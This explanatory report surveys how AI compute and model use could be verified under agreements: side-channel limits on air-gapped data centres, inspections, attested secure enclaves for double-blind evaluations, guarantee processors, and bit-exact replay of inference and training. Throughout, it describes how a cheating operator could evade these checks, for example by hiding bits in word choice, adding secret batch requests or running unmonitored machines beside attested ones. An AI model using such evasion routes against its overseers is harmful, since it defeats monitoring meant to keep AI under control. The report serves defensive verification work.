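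Computer scientists have tested something closer to the controller. In TrustGuard, a small chip sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases only results that match. They tested the system in simulation and built a prototype of the chip from 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough that a mathematical proof of its correctness is realistic. But TrustGuard has only one of these chips, so rival states would both have to trust it. Another project, SAFER PATH, spread programs across many untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA and so did not test whether different hardware gives better protection.

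Cankaya does not yet know how to install each side's machines securely in the audit environment or how to power them. It is also undecided who will provide the device that feeds in the data before the splitters copy it, and how many environments there should be. If every data centre has its own, no records have to travel, but each additional environment is another place where secrets could leak. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data off-site, as in the older idea of a mutually trusted data centre.

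### How much can leak through an air gap

An air gap stops data from leaving through a cable but not through a side channel, an unintended physical route such as radio emission. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which Cankaya wrote after three weeks of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys these routes. It covers the prover's AI servers, where the prover might try to smuggle data past the network taps, and divides the routes into electromagnetic signals, sound, electrical signals in conductors, light in fibres, and people with physical access.

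The survey does not try to block these routes completely. It tries to make them slow, and it uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to calculate how slow:

C = B log2(1 + SNR)

C is the maximum number of bits per second that a channel can carry. B is the channel's bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies available to the sender. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the background noise. In a channel 10,000 hertz wide, if the signal is as strong as the noise, SNR is 1 and the limit is 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the limit rises to about 67,000. If the noise is 1,000 times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 14. No equipment, however advanced, can exceed these limits, and real equipment never quite reaches them.

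MIRI considers a leak of a few thousand bits a second tolerable. Its main example is a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, or 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking the whole model would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. That rate would also be too slow for the usual way of training one model across many racks, which requires the racks to exchange far more data.

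But many secrets are much smaller than a model. At 5,000 bits a second, a page of text can leak in about five seconds, and 54 megabytes can leak in a day. That is enough for the description of a new training algorithm or many users' medical records. The prover could also use a forbidden model in secret, because at 16 to 32 bits per token, the leak would carry more than 150 tokens of hidden answers a second, faster than anyone could read them. Cankaya lists what a cheater could do at a given rate of leakage as an open question.

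The three-year figure also assumes a single leak. MIRI's example defence encloses each unit of eight 72-chip racks separately, so a site with 200,000 chips would have about 350 units. If each unit leaked 5,000 bits a second and the prover could combine the leaks, the same model would leak out in less than four days. The building's outer wall would therefore need its own strict limit on leakage.

Even 5,000 bits a second from a single leak would be far too much for the audit environment, because the verifier's programmable machines there handle the prover's weights and user data. Cankaya writes that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. He thinks a much stricter standard is practical because the environment may fill only three racks, which the prover can guard far more closely than a whole data centre.

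### Shielding, jamming and inspection

According to the formula, weakening the signal or adding noise slows a leak. MIRI proposes weakening radio signals with a sheet-metal enclosure around each unit of eight racks and more metal between the racks. Existing enclosures for government secrets can weaken some radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but AI racks need large openings for cooling and power, which would make that reduction hard to achieve. MIRI instead suggests a cheaper enclosure, with bends in the passages for air and cables, and jammers inside to compensate for the weaker shielding. On a channel one billion hertz wide, the noise would have to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal to hold the leak to 1,000 bits a second. The enclosure also keeps the jammers' noise from disturbing equipment outside.

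Jamming could make it harder for the verifier's sensors to detect a hidden transmitter. One remedy is to switch the jammer off briefly, at times the prover cannot predict, and listen. Another is to give the sensors a copy of the jamming noise to subtract from what they receive. Engineers have done this with ordinary radio equipment and reduced the noise by a factor of about 8,000. The sensors might also leak the prover's data, so Cankaya would let them send the verifier only an alarm.

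Filters on power cables block electrical signals, but they have to let the power through and usually leave a band of low frequencies open. MIRI calculates that such a band could carry between 10,000 and 67,000 bits a second on each cable, and one unit has 64 cables. Added noise could reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. Simpler measures include gaps and soft mounts between racks, which stop vibrations from spreading, and a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if anyone drilled up through the floor.

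MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' value of about $32 million. The estimate comes from one author, assumes mass production for data centres worldwide, and excludes guards and inspections. The cost of the power filters is the most uncertain, because manufacturers now make them largely by hand. Cankaya expects the parties to an agreement to want a prototype, and to have a team try to defeat it, before they rely on such a design.

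People need to watch all of these defences, since a prover could remove a filter or open an enclosure. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters. He would also have inspectors check randomly chosen equipment without warning, in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. Rivals have stationed inspectors at each other's sensitive sites before. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

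*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but says it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding AI audit standard it discusses combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed that standard, think it is not yet feasible.

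More thorough inspections are also more expensive. Visual checks and tests for radio leakage are quick enough that inspectors could cover most of a data centre. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal undeclared parts, and an X-ray can show where a component differs from its official design. The most thorough method is to take a rack away and dismantle it completely. A rack costs about $4 million, so dismantling ten could destroy up to $40 million of equipment per inspection. If the prover had altered one rack in a hundred, a random sample of ten would include an altered rack only about one time in ten. MIRI hopes the threat of inspection would still deter cheaters, but is not sure whether inspectors or cheaters would have the advantage.

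## Audits inside attested secure hardware

Cankaya's audit environment needs at least three clusters because neither side trusts the other's chips. Two parties who both trust a chip's manufacturer can use a single machine. Many server processors now have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, which shields code and data from the machine's owner. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running, so that a remote party can check the code before sending the processor anything secret. Chip makers designed these features for cloud customers who do not want the cloud company's staff to read their data.

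### From start-up to result

Suppose a regulator wants to ask model A secret questions about biological weapons, and the company that owns it will not hand over the weights. The two rent a machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE) from a cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a machine can keep each side's secret from the other.

The process begins in the factory, where Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

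When the machine starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The software then loads in layers, and each layer computes a hash of the next, called a measurement, before handing over control. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the audit program. The enclave also generates a new pair of encryption keys for the session.

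The regulator now sends a random number and asks for a report. The processor puts the number, the measurements and the session's public key into the report and signs it. The regulator checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the measurements match the software it expects. It also checks that the report contains the random number it sent, because a replayed old report would contain a different one. The company makes the same checks separately.

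The two sides release their secrets only after that. The company encrypts the weights and the regulator encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can unlock them. The enclave runs the test and sends out the agreed result, perhaps a single score. The memory key disappears when the enclave shuts down. Whoever launched the machine can switch it off but gains no other privilege.

The measurements are of little use unless the parties can connect them to code that people have read. Designers therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program and so the same measurement. A single outsider who gets a different measurement can expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are secret, so both parties have to rely on the manufacturer's claims about them.

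A large model also needs a graphics processor (GPU). In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) explains that Nvidia's H100 has its own identity key and attestation. The GPU and the main processor encrypt the data that pass between them.

### A model and a secret test in one enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind of test built at the University of Cambridge. The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the developer's model and certifies that the compressed version came from the original. In the second, the developer and the auditor load the model and the test into a fresh enclave, which publishes the score in a public log together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. In the third, another enclave serves the model to customers.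 This enclave starts only if the model's hash matches the audited one, and it attaches an attestation to each answer. An operator could then no longer show the auditor one model and serve a different one to customers who check the attestations.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The team therefore used a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and rounded each weight to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They then repeated the tests outside the enclave, on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

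| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent compared with the same number of ordinary cores, but it roughly doubled the price because it required a larger machine. Most of the cost came from running without a GPU. A 300-token answer took almost three minutes in the enclave and would take 1.5 seconds on the GPU. Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The 21.7 figure in the paper's summary compares the GPU with an ordinary processor, not with the enclave.

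The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the full-precision version on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the rounding and a shorter context, so it is little evidence of how enclaves affect accuracy. They expect a version with a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but they did not build one.

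Trask and colleagues have since used a protected GPU in a pilot, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August. They loaded a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave with one H100 on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with prompts that came from the industry body MLCommons and that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts on content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

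OpenMined's earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK institute, in 2024, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The new pilot is better evidence because both sides brought something they wanted to protect. It provides less evidence about computing overhead, because Trask and colleagues took their figure of under 5 percent from a 2023 Nvidia article instead of measuring it. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did.

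### Access beyond a chat interface

A benchmark needs only black-box access, which lets the evaluator send questions and read replies but not inspect the model's weights or activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) considers this typical of outside evaluations today. Black-box access is a poor way to look for an ability that a model has learned to hide. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that evaluators have to study a model's internals to uncover latent risks, and examined how they could do so securely.

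*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators get a black-box interface and minimal information. At the middle level, they see part of the model's workings and substantial documentation, and at the highest they can examine the internals in full. The paper proposes considering the highest level when a model's capabilities have jumped suddenly or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. Companies have reason to refuse because access could lead to theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model or its use as a weapon, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

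In *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, proposes a facility to resolve this conflict. The weights stay inside protected hardware, and a standard interface lets the evaluator analyse signals from inside the model without reading the weights. Whatever the evaluator wants to take away passes through a controlled exit that limits how much could leak.

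Controlling what leaves the secure hardware matters more here than in a benchmark, because detailed measurements of a model's internals can reveal far more about the weights than a score can. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a prover could rerun challenged computations in this design. It could therefore replace the three-cluster audit environment for parties who trust the same chips. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, describes working with Tlaie Boria on its own platform, so the idea is no longer only a proposal, though this account comes from the vendor.

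*Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the protocol whose AI auditor can give only four answers, limits how much information those answers can leak by capping the number of questions. Each answer carries at most two bits, so the answers to 100 questions could leak at most 200 bits. The prover sets how many questions the verifier may ask in a given period and how many times the auditor may consult the files for each question. Before the audit, the prover signs a list of hashes covering all its files, and the audit stops if a file does not match its hash.

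### A guarantee processor beside each AI chip

An enclave attests to one program, but a verifier may need to know everything a chip did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding hardware for this purpose, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore record the chip's work and sign receipts for it.

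Suppose a treaty limits the number of operations used to train a model, and 10,000 chips train one together. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and shares the count with the others over an encrypted connection. The verifier receives only a signed statement that the total stayed below the limit, so it doesn't learn the exact total or how the model works. Other signed statements could cover the training data, the result of a safety test or the chip's approximate location.

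The owner of the chip might try to break the seal and steal the signing key. Sensors in the enclosure would detect this and erase the key, and designers could also add tiny fuses that destroy the chip. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains when each response is necessary. For receipts about past work, it is enough that tampering leaves traces, because a covert adversary would have to open many enclosures to gain much, and an inspector would probably notice. Promises about future work need the fuses, because traces would not deter a state that openly leaves a treaty.

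A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by preventing a large training job from running without a licence. It might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if the owner skipped it. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would control the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states.

Timing is a serious difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the current wave of data centres. But they estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

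Engineers could save time by adding the hardware to existing chips. They could, for example, replace the network card that carries an AI chip's traffic with one that contains the guarantee processor. An attacker could detach an added part more easily than a built-in one, so the security of this design would depend more on its enclosure. New firmware would be even quicker, but it would be only as secure as the chip it runs on.

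Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, although early ones may have to compromise on security. To win the trust of rival states, they propose publishing the whole design and having all sides monitor production. Inspectors would still need a way to tell whether the factory followed the published design, which is the problem that led Cankaya to give up on shared chips.

### How close these methods are to use

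Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, has rated the readiness of such methods in two surveys, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) and *Beyond Training* (September 2026), the second of which covers inference. In each, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". In *Beyond Training*, "near-term" means about two to three years and "requires R&D" means about five to ten.

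| Method | Survey | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation based on today's commercial TEEs | April | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access | April | Requires R&D |
| TEE attestation of what an AI chip was used for | April | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | April | Requires R&D |
| Attestation that a given model produced an answer inside a TEE | September | Near-term |
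| A hardware certificate for every output | September | Requires R&D |

The September rating may be too cautious for attested inference. Ansari relied on May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He found that none of them offered attested inference through their usual developer interfaces, and he attributed this to product decisions rather than missing technology. He left out Microsoft's Azure, which he expected to add little to his findings on OpenAI. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service that runs a language model inside a TEE. Microsoft publishes a policy, which outsiders can verify, stating which versions of the model, the surrounding software and the standing instructions it has approved. Gloria Z also lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as already having enclave-based AI services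 in production.

Frontier models are harder to protect because they need many GPUs at once. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that protected modes did not yet work across several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. The 2026 Gemini pilot still used a single GPU, and Trask and colleagues say large clusters are their next milestone. A frontier training run can use tens of thousands of chips, so attesting one is much further off than attesting a small model's answers.

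### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the code, but people still have to decide whether it is the right code. This was difficult in the Gemini pilot because both sides had secret software as well as secret data, so neither could publish everything for the other to read. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending a message over the network.

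Some of Google's software used proprietary functions, however, and the team judged replacing them too much work. AVERI therefore agreed to a test in which it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. Outsiders could not rebuild Google's operating system and get the same measurement, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and checked the attestation reports. The test questions were supposed to stay secret from Google DeepMind, yet the evaluators relied on Google for the building, the operating system and part of the verification. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to revisit them.

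Even with published code, the measurement may not cover everything that matters. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this risk after auditing WhatsApp's enclave design. An operator can change the program's behaviour through a setting that lies outside the measurement, and the attestation will stay the same. Measurements taken at start-up also may not reveal an attacker who takes over the operating system later.

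Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer's keys. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key, or can get a false one certified, can produce a valid report about any software without having the chip. A few companies, chiefly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, create and certify these keys. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept, and says that extra keys held by other parties could spread the trust but not remove the need for it.

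The chip's owner can also attack it physically. Since 2025 researchers have published attacks that extract secrets by tampering with a machine's memory or the wires leading to it, and manufacturers generally don't design these products to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Locked cages and cameras are a reasonable defense against a dishonest technician, but not against an attacker who owns the building.

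An attestation covers one virtual machine, but the same computer can run several. An operator could run an approved model in an attested enclave and start a second, unmonitored virtual machine beside it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverted 1 percent of that capacity to secret work, it could perform 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in less than four months. Every attestation the verifier received in that time could be genuine. A guarantee processor might solve this problem, since it would monitor all of a chip's work. With today's TEEs, the verifier needs other evidence, such as network taps or measurements of power use.

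### Which parties can rely on it

Attestation works best when a developer and an outside evaluator use a cloud company that neither owns. Stealing the model or the test questions would usually require help from both the cloud company and the chip maker, and neither has much reason to risk its business by helping. The developer and evaluator can use attestation today for a test that fits on one GPU, if they can agree on the code.

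A regulator and a company in the same country can probably rely on attested secure hardware, for instance to confirm that a service runs only approved models. According to the April survey, commercial cheats are likely to exploit mostly weak firmware or flaws in the checking software, which existing defences can address. The survey also notes that those defences do not protect a GPU from physical attack. A company that runs its own data centre has physical access to the chips, so the regulator should add seals and unannounced inspections, or require that the tests run elsewhere. Evidence of tampering is a useful deterrent because courts can punish a company that breaks a seal.

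Rival states can't rely on present attested secure hardware to audit each other. If China verified an American data centre, it would have to trust keys that American companies issue and that Washington might be able to obtain. If the United States verified a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would have access to the chips and the laboratories to take them apart. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms in his September survey adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

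Repeating an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers is a partial remedy. Schnabl and colleagues point out that each party could then rely on whichever attestation it trusts. But every additional enclave receives a copy of the weights and the test, and an attacker needs to break only one enclave to steal both. Rivals could accept that risk for an openly published model, but for a secret one they would need either guarantee processors that both sides can inspect or a design without shared trusted chips.

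## Checking a record by running the computation again

The central test of a challenged record is to run the computation again, whether on three separate clusters or in one attested enclave. But AI chips often produce slightly different numbers when they repeat a computation, and a prover can hide things in those differences.

### One request, repeated

The prover commits to model A in advance by giving the verifier a hash of the model's weights. The record of the 14:05 exchange contains the question, the answer and the settings, including the seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. The same probabilities and seed give the same token.

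Once the hashes match, the checking machine gives model A the question and feeds in the recorded answer token by token. The machine doesn't let model A write freely because one different word near the start could change everything after it. At each position, the machine computes which token model A would have drawn next and compares it with the recorded one. If the operator had used a forbidden model instead, the tokens would soon differ.

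A sabotaged machine could report a match for every token it received, so a careful checker also compares activations, which the machine has to compute itself. The check still depends on a trusted computer to make the comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests using ordinary processors or a trusted execution environment (TEE) and keeping the code simple, since the checker doesn't need to be fast.

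### Why the numbers change

Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of every number and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 makes 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts from the right, 0.4 + 0.4 makes 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 makes 100.8, which rounds to 101. The chip rounds correctly in both cases, but the order of addition changes the result.

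AI chips round in binary and keep more digits in most sums, but the problem is the same. A large model may add thousands of products to compute a single number. The chip divides the sum among many parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing at once. A different order usually changes only the last digits, but if two tokens are almost tied in the draw, that can change which one is picked.

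A checker that accepts any token close enough to its own result still lets the prover leak information through word choice, the same problem that weakens network taps. If "big" and "large" would both pass, the prover can write "big" for 0 and "large" for 1.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting this leak by testing how well a permitted computation predicts each recorded token. In the standard measure from information theory, a token that the computation gives a probability of p contains −log2(p) unexplained bits, which is zero bits if p is 1 and one bit if p is one half. The leak of 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume for network taps corresponds to a typical p of about 93 percent.

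The prover can also use the tolerance to hide extra work. Chips process requests in groups called batches, and the prover could add an undeclared 33rd request to a declared batch of 32. That might change the last digits of the other answers, but the prover could blame ordinary rounding.

The tolerance has to be much wider when a system searches documents or calls outside tools as well as running a model. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested a checker that compared the meaning of answers. The checker accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers to the wrong question, but it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the right question. Repeating the run more often did not help, because the acceptable range was too wide. Adjusting the range to each run caught 19 of the 29 fabrications. For tools whose results change,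 the operator can record the result and the checker can reuse it, though this does not prove that the tool returned it.

### Repeating inference to the last bit

For the model itself, exact repetition turns out to be easier than many engineers assumed. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, published in June, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from settings that nobody wrote down. To make a run repeatable, the prover has to record:

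- the exact model of chip;
- the weights, in the compressed or uncompressed format that the chips used;
- how the chips divided the work, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
- the versions of all relevant software, including any custom code;
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per step. Systems that read new prompts and write answers in the same step also have to record the length of each sequence and whether the chip was reading or writing it.

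Cankaya rented Nvidia chips from two cloud companies and ran two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or switching on their settings for repeatable results. The models included versions of Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. When the recorded settings matched, the repeated numbers almost always matched to the last bit. In one test, each of seven Nvidia products gave identical internal numbers across ten repeats. Results from an H100 and an H200 also matched, but those from an H100 and an older A100 did not. Switching to a much later version of Nvidia's software shifted the internal numbers by 1 to 5 percent.

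The exception was atomic addition, in which many parallel units add their results to one shared total in whatever order they finish. That order can depend on memory delays or the chip's temperature, so it can't be reproduced from a record of the settings. Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain routines that unpack weights stored as small whole numbers. Because of them, runs of the model Kimi-K2-Thinking could not be repeated exactly. Runs of Qwen3 8B could be repeated exactly with one unpacking routine but not with another, so a treaty could require operators to use routines without atomic additions.

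An auditor may not have the same chips as the prover, so Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU. It copies how the chip cuts off digits when adding groups of products, and it uses stored tables for functions that the chip only approximates. In a test of one part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, all 71 million numbers matched those from an A100. Results for another part also matched on the L40, L40S and H100, and Cankaya checked the whole model on an A100 with short inputs. The program failed on some very short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software used an undocumented routine.

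A verifier that has no AI chips it trusts could therefore do the check on simpler processors. But the program does not yet imitate mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic, so supporting these models seems to require only more engineering. The program also covers only Nvidia chips, although other researchers have measured how AMD's chips round numbers.

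Imitating a GPU is slow, but an auditor only has to check a sample. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of average length a day would take about three high-end server processors, and checking 32,000 very long requests would take about 275. Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to multiply both figures by at least ten, to roughly 30 and 2,750. The upper figure leaves out the paper's assumption that processors run at 60 percent of full speed, and including it gives nearly 4,600. The paper's summary of "tens to hundreds" is therefore fair for ordinary traffic but too low for the heaviest case. Even thousands of processors would cost little compared with a data centre with 100,000 AI chips.

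If the computation can be repeated exactly, the prover can't choose between similar outputs such as "big" and "large". Exact repetition also saves storage, because the prover can keep a hash of one set of activations from late in the computation instead of the activations themselves. Changing a single bit anywhere earlier in the computation will almost certainly change that hash.

Rerunning the computation is less reliable at exposing the secret 33rd request. In Cankaya's tests, batch size did not affect how the chips processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the traffic data he cites is about 5,400 tokens. Batch size still usually affected how the chips generated the answer, though neighbouring sizes sometimes gave identical numbers. The content of the other requests never affected the numbers, so an operator could also replace a declared request with a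 secret one. Recording whole batches would help, because the checker could then compare every request in the batch with the taps' hashes.

Newer software may remove this clue. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to give the same numbers at any batch size, which makes a computation easier to repeat exactly but hides the batch size from anyone who sees only the output. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to measure.

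### Repeating part of a training run

Training is harder to check in pieces. Every answer to a customer starts from the same fixed weights, but each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced and also needs the optimizer state, which consists mainly of running averages of past corrections and often takes more space than the weights. To replay step 5,000, a checker needs the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 4,999, along with the data batch, random numbers and learning rate used in step 5,000. The learning rate sets the size of each correction.

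Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves intermediate states, and the checker replays the steps that changed the weights most and accepts a result if it is within a set tolerance of the saved state. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 critique by Fang and colleagues for the danger that an attacker can stay within the tolerance at every step and still change the model a great deal overall.

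Three systems from 2026 are meant to fix this for clients who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tolerance but measures it differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, which divides both the model and the training run into small pieces. ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact match.

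| | OVIG | AFTune | ReplayAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed by hashes | The training state at the end of each interval, up to 2,000 steps long | The numbers that cross the edges of each block, a few layers over a few steps | Every step, with a full saved state every five steps |
| Replayed | Randomly chosen intervals | Sampled blocks, inside a TEE | Sampled steps, starting from the last saved state |
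| Comparison | Gradients, within a measured tolerance | Recorded numbers, within a rounding tolerance | Exact match |
| Detection | No attack in the tests passed | Depends on the share of blocks sampled | 23% chance of catching five bad steps in 200 by checking ten at random |
| Cost | 14.3% more computation | Low added training time, according to its designers | 13–50% longer training for a model with 7 billion weights |

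OVIG's operators set its tolerance by experiment. Before the real run, they repeat a short stretch of honest training on different chips (ten types in the paper, including one from AMD), measure how far the gradients differ, and triple the resulting limit. The checker later compares the whole distribution of differences with this limit, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it. The attack failed against OVIG but succeeded against proof-of-learning, even when proof-of-learning checked every step.

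This is good evidence against the attacks that were tested, but a better attacker may exist. OVIG is not designed to catch cheating that leaves the gradients almost unchanged, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state. The tolerance also produces false alarms. OVIG rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals when a limit set on one dataset was reused on another. A cloud customer could probably accept that rate, but between rival states, one false accusation in about 90 checks would be a serious problem.

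ReplayAudit avoids both difficulties by using software settings that make training repeat exactly, which account for almost all of its overhead. The hashes and saved states add less than 1 percent. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched to the last bit, though the checker needed the same type of chip and the same software. Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer exact methods for training because they make runs stable and easier to reproduce, so ReplayAudit might add little overhead for a large developer.

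In a full trial, Xia and colleagues trained a model for 100 steps and falsified three of them. The checker drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported no change to the weights when they should have changed. The training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half, even though it stopped at the first failure.

Xia and colleagues also tried to save time by checking the steps that looked most unusual in the trainer's own reports. This cut audit time by 49 to 67 percent when the violation was a wrong learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates, the unusual-looking steps were the wrong ones to check, and the audit took 38 percent longer than with random checks. A trainer that knows the method could also smooth its reports so that no step stands out, so a verifier facing a rival state should probably choose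 steps at random.

These experiments are all far smaller than a frontier training run. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 100 days in 100,000 steps. The whole cluster would take two days to run one OVIG interval of 2,000 steps, and a single rack of 72 chips would need about nine months to replay it. With five-step intervals, the rack could replay one in about 17 hours, but the prover would have to save its full training state 20,000 times. For a model with a trillion weights, each saved state might take up 10 terabytes, which adds up to 200 petabytes. AFTune's blocks look more practical at this scale, because the checker can replay a few layers without loading the rest of the model. AFTune also hides the weights from the client, while OVIG and ReplayAudit let the checkers see everything and so would have to run in an audit environment.

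Replaying a few steps correctly does not prove that they belong to the run that produced the final model. A prover could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one, which Baker and colleagues call a "glue-ing" attack. OVIG makes this harder by using the same sealed state as the end of one interval and the start of the next. Baker and colleagues would also test whether the record as a whole is plausible. For example, the saved models should improve at about the rate researchers expect from the amount of training, and most gradients should not be near-copies of each other. If the verifier has accounted for all the prover's chips, the prover also has limited computing power to forge a convincing record.

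### Whether the program was allowed

A successful replay proves that the declared program ran, but not that it was permitted. In the three systems above, the client writes the training instructions and only needs to know whether the cloud company followed them. Under a treaty, the prover writes the instructions, so the verifier also has to decide whether the treaty permits them.

The simplest way to decide whether a computation complies is to check it against a list of approved models and code. A regulator or treaty body tests model A, reads the software that runs it and puts the hashes of both on the list. The audit then only requires looking up two hashes. The list needs both because approved software can run a forbidden model, and altered software could train model A while appearing to serve it. In the system overview, Cankaya proposes requiring AI systems to be on such a list before anyone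 uses them, even inside the company that made them.

The list would have to be very long or very restrictive. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so every fine-tuned version needs its own entry, and Jin and colleagues report that customers have made hundreds of thousands of them through OpenAI's service alone. Approving code is also slow, because operators often update their software to make it faster and code can be written to disguise what it does. No general method can determine the behaviour of every program, so the approving body would have to insist on code simple enough to analyse. Developers would also have to let someone examine unreleased models, which they may regard as their most valuable secrets.

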